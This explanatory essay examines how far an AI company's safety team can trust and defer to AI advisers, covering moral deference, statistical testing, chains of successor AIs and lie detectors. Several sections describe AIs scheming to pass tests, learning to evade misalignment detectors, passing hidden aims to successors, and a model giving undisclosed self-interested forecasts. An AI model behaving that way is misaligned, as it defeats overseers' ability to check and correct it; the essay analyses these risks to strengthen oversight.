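Bentham's Bulldog points out that representative democracy is also a kind of handoff, but voters can question and remove their representatives. If the new model misleads its users, someone at the company should have to explain the decision to go ahead. "The AI told us it was harmless" would be a poor explanation from people who knew nobody had tested the AI on such questions. People who don't feel responsible for a decision may also make more mistakes, as in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

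Schulman proposes that AIs ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as firing someone or spending a large sum. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits, not just click "OK", and the AI might have to teach them the background and quiz them on it. This would make it clear who had approved what. He admits that there would be pressure to drop the rule because it slows things down, and that regulators might use it to protect jobs that AIs should be able to do. The rule has another limit in the case of the honesty forecast, since a team member could pass a quiz on the AI's reasoning without knowing whether its main assumption was true.

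Habitual deference can also weaken people's own skills. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that substituting calculation for human judgment could change human morality, perhaps irreversibly. The article doesn't measure this effect, and nobody knows how large it would be on a safety team. The loss is easy to overlook because no single decision causes it, but after three years of deferring, a team could be in the position Lackey warned about, with little skill of its own to rely on if the AI starts to forecast badly.

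By then the company may struggle to take authority back. Bentham's Bulldog suggests making an early handover reversible through a legal process, and asks why it should be riskier to give AIs power that may later return to humans than to leave humans with power that may later pass to AIs. The question is fair, since people have kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. One answer is that people who keep authority can still give it up later, while people who have handed it to much more capable AIs can recover it only if the AIs cooperate or the legal process can force them to. Bentham's Bulldog also expects competition to favor handing decisions over, which would also discourage anyone from taking them back.

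### Moral and political questions

Part of the safety team's question is moral, because judging how honest the next model is means weighing lies against omissions. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map gives directions, and asks why relying on it seems wrong. He separates several kinds of deference, which would look like this for the team:

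- It relies on the AI for a fact, such as what users end up believing after a vague answer.
- It tells the AI how much it cares about lies and omissions, and lets the AI work out which matters more in this case.
- It accepts from the AI a value it didn't hold before, such as that honesty never requires volunteering bad news.

Howell finds the first unproblematic, the second somewhat troubling and the last most troubling.

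To build a moral track record for an AI adviser, an overseer has to know which of its past answers were right. Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?* explains the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that we have no independent way to identify moral experts, so we should treat other people as our equals on moral questions. This means that an AI adviser's high score on a moral benchmark may show only that it agrees with whoever wrote the answers. McGrath's argument would also leave the overseer unable to regard his own moral judgment as more credible than other people's, as Sherman (2014) notes in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* before challenging the argument.

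McGrath also raises a puzzle. If there are moral facts, some people should know them better than others, yet deferring to those people still seems wrong.

Even defining accuracy is difficult. In population ethics, totalism holds that a population's value is its total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, a world with an enormous number of barely happy people could be close to ideal on the first theory and worse than nothing on the second. Whether an AI would be right to recommend creating that world therefore depends on the theory used to mark its answer. Cholbi argues that what makes someone a moral expert also depends on which moral theory is true. AI benchmarks use different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions, according to MINT's *Language Model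 Moral Competence*. Philosopher Joshua May of the University of Alabama at Birmingham and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in *Nature* that current tests can't prove that a model is morally competent, according to the university.

Howell's partial answer is that someone who judges well about some values could check an adviser's record on those and then defer to it about others. This is premise 2 applied to morality, and it needs the same evidence that ability carries over. Bentham's Bulldog relies on a similar step in arguing that, to know whether an AI's moral conclusions are true or merely ones it likes, we should first establish that the AI is good at philosophy and then ask it.

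Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, objects to moral deference even when the adviser is reliable. She thinks a virtuous person understands why an action is right, and so can explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills allows that children may need to defer, as may adults whose judgment is biased. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognizing the less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who pointed them out. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that deference can be less than ideal without being bad and without being worse than ignoring a reliable adviser.

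Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, begins his argument with the people a mistake would hurt. He argues that we must minimize our risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so we are sometimes morally required to defer to an expert. He explains our discomfort with moral deference as a concern about what moral emotions are directed at. We want people to care about someone's suffering, and a person who helps only because an expert said it was right may care about doing right but not about the sufferer.

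If an AI had a 10% chance of being wrong about a moral question and the team had a 30% chance, refusing to defer would triple the risk to everyone affected so that the team could use its own judgment. Enoch's argument is convincing in that case. But nobody knows how to establish the AI's chance of error, a difficulty that McGrath's argument brings out.

Hills's view suggests that an AI adviser should instead give reasons the team can use without it. If the AI argues that leaving out a safety warning is dishonest but leaving out a tactless opinion isn't, team members could try to judge for themselves whether the next ten omissions are dishonest. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can pass on moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than purely deferential.

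People don't reliably judge moral advice by the adviser's record or reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) showed some participants an AI giving sensible advice and others an AI giving irrelevant advice. The AI's later advice on everyday moral dilemmas persuaded both groups equally. In another experiment, good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons at all, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a different result from 18 moral dilemmas, in which an AI's recommendations influenced people about as much as human social pressure when the AI gave its reasoning, and less when it didn't. If Landes and colleagues are right, a safety team's members may take moral advice without considering the AI's record, even if someone has compiled one.

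Political questions add the problem of who is entitled to decide. Even if a company's AI predicted perfectly how each training method would affect lies and omissions, users could still disagree about which they would rather put up with. Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation may be valuable only because of the decisions it produces, in which case a sufficiently wise AI could make the choice for users. People who think those affected have a right to a say would object even if the AI chose well. The team needn't settle that dispute to use the AI's predictions, but it should publish the choice between lies and omissions as the company's own, so that users can challenge it.

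## How trust can be extended to a new domain

A new domain becomes a demonstrated one once someone has checked enough of the AI's answers there. The number needed depends on how rare failures have to be.

### How many checked cases a team needs

Suppose an AI fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

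With a p of 1%, this falls to 5% at about 300 cases. A team that has checked 300 cases and found no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, in the sense that an AI with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. The general version is known as the rule of three:

> no failures in n cases puts the failure rate below about 3/n

A single failure raises the number of cases by more than half.

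| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |

To show that the AI gets fewer than 5% of its year-long honesty forecasts wrong, the safety team would need 60 correct ones in a row. At one forecast a month, the last result would arrive almost six years after the first question. The company could train 60 small models at once and have all the results in a year, but those models might be similar. Suppose there are six groups of ten models, each group built from the same starting model, and the AI's errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 cases would then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and 60 correct forecasts would only rule out error rates above roughly a quarter.

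The bound also applies only to cases like the ones checked. If 290 of the 300 cases were bug fixes and ten were forecasts, the team has ruled out a 1% failure rate for that mixture. For forecasts alone, the ten cases are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%.

Requiring an AI to make no mistakes in 60 test cases can reject a good AI and still let a bad one through. An AI that is right 99% of the time will fail this test about 45% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing, but if a company tests ten such versions and keeps whichever one passes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 38%. The company should therefore count every version it tested, including those it abandoned.

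The running case doesn't get as far as any of this, because 16 of the AI's 40 checked forecasts about training changes were wrong.

### Full, partial and task-by-task deference

Counting an AI's failures works when someone can eventually check its answers. Redwood Research's proposal for deferring to AIs is mainly about work that might take people years to check, such as deciding how a company should manage the risks from its own AI systems.

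Under full deference, as the proposal describes it, people use and trust the AI for everything and no longer have control, so they would be in trouble if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the reliance on the AI and the loss of control come in degrees. Under partial deference, people might keep some weak safeguards, let the AI handle certain domains that are hard to check, and do the work in other domains themselves. For example, if the AI were good at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI was ready to take over.

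A developer can also defer to the AI on some tasks but not others. It accepts the AI's output on those tasks without checking it, though it probably still restricts what the AI can do while working on them. Redwood Research expects this to matter well before full deference does. The safety team faces this choice too, because it could accept the honesty forecast and still check every line of code.

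The proposal is written for a developer with little time. Redwood Research considers rushed deference hugely risky and would much rather gain more time, but thinks rushed deference may be the best option left if nobody can delay.

### Why the proposal prefers a weaker AI

Redwood Research would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, whereas the argument for deferring seems to imply that a more capable AI always deserves more deference.

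More capable AIs are more likely to scheme, and their scheming is harder to detect. People can judge a weaker AI's work more easily, which makes it easier to train the AI to do what they want on tasks where they can't judge its work. A weaker AI is also easier to contain during testing and does less damage if someone steals it.

Extra ability makes premise 2 more likely and, beyond some point, premise 3 less likely. Suppose one AI has a 70% chance of being good enough at the task and, if it is, a 95% chance of reporting honestly. For a stronger AI, those chances are 85% and 75%. The chance that both premises hold is then about 67% for the weaker AI and 64% for the stronger one. Slightly different numbers would give the stronger AI the higher chance, and nobody knows the real ones. Redwood Research admits that the best level of ability would be hard to estimate even at the time.

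The proposal mostly dismisses the extra speed of a stronger AI as a reason to use one. AIs as able as top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, and the slow part would be the months people spend working out whether to trust them. A fast AI can also investigate whether to hand over to a stronger one, a question people would struggle to answer in the time available.

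### What the proposal assumes about deception

Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming and other problems that would make tests misleading, such as poisoned training data or an AI that behaves differently because it can tell it is in a test.

This sets aside a large part of the problem. Redwood Research thinks that, for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk would come from schemers, and that ruling them out is most of the difficulty in reaching something like 95% assurance. For a developer that takes fewer precautions, it expects somewhat more of the risk to come from AIs that are not wise, competent or well-intentioned enough.

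The rule of three shows why the assumption is necessary. It treats failures as random, but a deceptive AI could choose when to fail and so pass 300 or even 3,000 tests.

### Tests for work that is hard to check

Deception aside, the developer still has to find out whether the AI is able and willing to do good work that nobody can check. Redwood Research suggests several kinds of test.

One way to extend trust to a new domain is to test the AI in a similar field where people can judge the result. String theory, for example, is as abstract as some safety research, and physicists have decades of experience with it. A developer could train an AI only on material from before a certain date and see whether it makes the progress that people made afterward. This takes a lot of effort, because later results tend to leak into the training data and the developer might have to train a model from scratch.

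Another way to extend trust is to give the AI trial work in the new domain, starting with smaller problems. Redwood Research thinks that a developer could run quite long trials. If the AI will eventually work unsupervised for five months, a one-month trial leaves only a factor of five to extrapolate. An AI working at 50 times human speed would do about four years' worth of human work in that month. People would then have to assess that work, which could take them years if checking an argument is about as hard as producing it. Redwood Research regards this as a bigger difficulty than the extrapolation.

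One weakness of both tests is that the AI may have read the answer. A developer could avoid this by asking the AI to reproduce or improve on unpublished research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organizations that study risks from AI, both have unpublished work that may resemble the hardest research people would want to delegate to an AI.

Forecasting can test whether an AI applies itself to something nobody trained it to do. The developer gives the AI a large budget and asks for the most accurate predictions it can produce. A well-motivated AI might train a copy of itself to forecast, check where the copy does badly and combine several methods. If the developer has already trained the AI on forecasting, a good score shows that it can forecast but is much weaker evidence of how it would approach the next unfamiliar task.

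The most ambitious test varies the quality of supervision. The developer trains several versions of an AI, varying how careful the graders are and whether the tasks take an hour or a week. It then measures how well each version behaves on tasks that are longer or harder to check than those in its training. Ideally, the results would form a curve that the developer could extend to the real work.

Suppose an AI supervised only on one-day tasks reports honestly 98% of the time on those, 96% on four-day tasks and 94% on 16-day tasks. If the rate kept falling two points each time the task length quadrupled, it would be about 90% on 256-day tasks. If a version with much worse supervision did almost as well, the developer would have some reason to think that good behavior did not depend on close supervision. The 256-day forecast still assumes that the trend continues, and people would already have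 needed a way to tell which reports on the 16-day tasks were honest.

The same method can show whether an AI has merely learned its graders' opinions. A developer could use quick judgments to choose a training method, then have better judges spend much longer on the same work. A large drop in the score would suggest that the AI had learned what quick judges like.

Redwood Research thinks these tests would help a developer improve its AI, but doesn't expect them to provide high assurance. The real work would be much larger than any trial, and some of it, such as building a more capable successor, is too dangerous to try as a test. Testing would be much easier if the developer had a few years, but would probably be "a huge mess" if it had only a few months and capabilities were advancing quickly.

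### A chain of small steps

The tests might be good enough for a modest AI doing modest work, but people would still need a way to extend trust to harder work. Redwood Research hopes that an AI that starts out good enough would make its successors more trustworthy than itself, so that people would only have to get the first one roughly right. It calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach.

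Some alignment researchers describe extending trust in steps, so that no evaluator has to judge work very different from what it has already handled. People first check an AI on projects that would take a skilled person a month. Many copies of that AI then build a successor and check it on two-month projects, and copies of the successor build the next AI and check it on four-month projects. After seven doublings, an AI is doing work that would take a person more than ten years.

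Sceptics ask how people who can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI's arguments. Training rewards output that somebody recognizes as good. If a company's judges reward essays that say everything is fine, the company will get an AI that writes such essays, and adding more AIs to the chain won't change what the first one learned.

Defenders of the chain reply that the judges should compare how the AI changes its mind when it gets new evidence with how the most reasonable people they know do it, rather than reward its conclusions. An AI that had learned to do this well could end up with better views than its teachers, as students sometimes do. Defenders also point out that the alternative is oversight by people, who make mistakes and leak secrets, so the AIs only have to be safer than the people they replace.

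But judging whether someone has updated sensibly on a confusing question takes much the same skill as judging the answer. A company could end up with an AI whose reasoning looks careful to people who can't tell whether it is. Trust could be misplaced even if the AI isn't deceptive. An honest, kind paediatrician put in charge of a central bank might do a great deal of harm because they don't know what to do about inflation.

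These critics reject premise 2, because success on work that people can judge may not carry over to arguments they can't. Defenders accept premise 2 as long as each step is small. They think people's main remaining task is to secure premise 3 by making sure that the first AIs aren't faking good behavior, and they expect ordinary experiments to make progress on that. A second group of critics rejects premise 3. They expect an AI capable of a few months of serious independent thought to be scheming already, and they doubt that anyone would know how to fix it.

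### Training against warning signs

If a lie detector flags a model, the company could train the model until the detector stops flagging it, but that might only teach the model to lie in ways the detector misses. Or the company could discard the model, train another one by a different method, and use the detector only to decide which models to keep.

Suppose half of the company's training methods produce deceptive models, and the detector flags 90% of deceptive models and no honest ones. If the company discards every flagged model, about 9% of the models it keeps will be deceptive. If training models against the detector has reduced the share of deceptive models it catches to 20%, about 44% of the models the company keeps will be deceptive.

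Discarding models is clearly better here, but how well it works depends on how many of the models are honest. If nine in ten methods produced deceptive models, almost half of the models that passed the untouched detector would be deceptive. The company would also have to discard many expensive models before one passed, perhaps with a competitor close behind.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal use a very simple simulation to show how a misalignment detector could fail during training. Training rewards the simulated model for being capable and for looking aligned to the detector, and occasionally nudges it toward misalignment. Whenever the detector detects misalignment, training makes the model a little more aligned and the detector a little less reliable. The detector ends up reporting perfect alignment while misalignment accumulates. The simulation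 has only four adjustable numbers, so it shows how this could happen but not how fast it would happen in a real AI. Making the detector less reliable might also damage parts of the model needed for other work, which would slow the process.

### Whether errors build up along the chain

If each link in a chain of ten has a 5% chance of going wrong and nothing is ever repaired, the chain has only a 60% chance of being sound. Defenders of the chain expect it to do better, because the AIs would look for one another's faults. Suppose each generation still has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, but the next one has a 50% chance of finding and fixing an existing fault. The chance of a fault then levels off at about 9%, however long the chain gets.

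The chance of repairing a fault therefore depends heavily on what kind of fault it is. An AI that reasons badly about statistics would presumably welcome the correction, and its successor might too. But an AI with a hidden aim would try to pass that aim on to its successor, and the chance of repair could be close to zero. This is why defenders of the chain put so much weight on ruling out deception at the start.

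Clymer and colleagues examine the pessimistic hypothesis that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment, provided their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. The idea borrows from thermodynamics. Alignment is a very particular state, like a warm pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to lead away from such states.

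They also give a good reason to doubt the hypothesis. An AI with misalignment that developers don't notice is also in a very specific state, so random changes should be unlikely to produce that state too. The hypothesis requires that there be many more ways of being secretly misaligned than of being aligned, and as far as they know, nobody has tested whether there are.

Clymer and colleagues review mixed evidence for the hypothesis. Researchers have found that AI agents' goals shift while the agents work, that further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appears mostly benign, even though the model wasn't trained to be harmless or honest. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents, but that it's too early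 to say whether it will hold for more powerful ones.

In another of their simulations, 10,000 AIs start out aligned and drift at different rates. At every step, developers replace the misaligned AIs they can detect with aligned ones modeled on the survivors. Alignment still declines, but more and more slowly, because the AIs that drift fastest are replaced first. The loss between steps 10 and 20 is about the same as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. When the starting population contains fewer AIs that drift very slowly, alignment declines much further before leveling off. Whether a chain of AIs is safe might therefore depend on how easily a developer can find stable ones to begin with, which the developer could try to measure.

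### AI advisers in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its AI isn't capable of causing a disaster, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted to behave well. When people can no longer judge such arguments themselves, the developer could rely on an AI adviser to judge them. The adviser might read thousands of pages of experiments and report that the next model is safe to deploy.

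This is pure deference, and it needs its own safety case. The developer has to show that the adviser is honest and judges this kind of evidence well. As with sandwiching, the developer can test this only on questions with known answers. If a safety case included the safety team's forecast as "our AI predicts that the change will not affect honesty", the strength of that claim would depend on the adviser's 40 checked forecasts, and a reader who saw the 16 failures would give it little weight.

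An adviser's approval can also go out of date. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* points out that when AI companies report on the risk from models they use internally, they commonly rely on alignment tests from before deployment. A model that was benign in those tests could develop dangerous motivations during deployment, and these could become widespread. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for AIs to become consistently hostile in the near future. If so, a company that let an AI work more independently because of its test results would need to keep testing it for as long as the arrangement lasted, because the 300 clean cases would be evidence only about the AI as it was when the team checked them.

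### The tests applied to the honesty forecast

The safety team could start by testing the AI on past training changes, since it wouldn't have to wait a year for the results. If the company has kept logs of its older models, people could use today's tools to judge how honest each model was. The team would then give the AI the details of each old training change and ask how it affected the model. If the AI made no mistakes on 30 changes, the team could rule out a failure rate above about 10%. The judgments would be imperfect, since it's often hard to tell from a log whether a model was lying or simply wrong. The old models were also weaker than the next one will be, so the AI's record on them might not carry over.

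The company's unpublished experiments are useful for the same reason as the institutes' unpublished research. If the company once found that a certain kind of training data made a model evasive and never published the result, the AI can't have read about it in a paper. But the team must make sure that the AI hasn't seen the result in an internal document, which is harder now that AIs do so much of the company's work.

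The team should also count how many harmful changes the AI has judged. Suppose one training change in ten makes a model less honest. About six of every 60 changes would then be harmful, so an AI that judged all 60 correctly would have shown only that it can recognize about six harmful changes. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of them, the team would need 60 harmful changes, or about 600 changes in all. The team could collect harmful changes faster by deliberately making small models dishonest, for example with training data that reward vague answers. Those changes would probably be easier to recognize than accidental ones, because somebody designed them to have an effect.

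Next, the team could train small models with graders of different quality, leave them to work for different lengths of time, and ask the AI to predict how honest each model would be over each period. This would test both the AI's forecasts and the assumption that honesty on short tests predicts honesty over longer periods. Within a month, the team would have results for periods of a day, a week and a month.

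The AI may also have an interest in the answer. Qureshi describes research in which Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, Claude's developer. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect, and Claude didn't disclose the bias. The honesty forecast also concerns the developer's own product. The team could describe the same training change as a competitor's and see whether the forecast becomes less favorable. If it does, at least one of the two forecasts is biased, and the difference between them would roughly indicate the size of the bias.

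None of this has to end in a single decision to trust the AI or not. The team could let the forecasts decide more as the evidence improves, with requirements along these lines:

| What the AI's forecasts may decide | Evidence the team needs first |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the team records them | None |
| Which changes to try on a small internal model | A better record than the team's own on the same questions |
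| Changes to products that the company can reverse within weeks | 60 forecasts over similar periods, with no harmful change called harmless |
| Changes to the training of the main model | The same for 60 harmful changes over a year, of several kinds, with separate evidence against deception |

The exact numbers should depend on the stakes. With 16 mistakes in 40 forecasts, the AI does not qualify for the third row. It may qualify for the second if the team did worse on the same 40 questions. Qualifying for the second row would still be useful, because the team would collect the evidence for the later rows through trials on small models.

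The team should decide in advance what would move the AI back up the table, because if one harmful change gets through, a team that relies on the forecasts will be tempted to call it a fluke. It can test that explanation on the next 60 cases, where a second miss would be unlikely if the true failure rate were 0.5% but likely if it were 5%. The team should also go back a row or two when there is a new version of the AI or a new kind of training change, and stay there until it has checked some cases.

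The team can reuse the checked cases when the company replaces the AI. It can give the next AI the same training details, withhold the outcomes, and score it within days. This works only if the outcomes stay out of every later model's training data, so the team would have to keep its best evidence secret from the systems that do most of the company's research.
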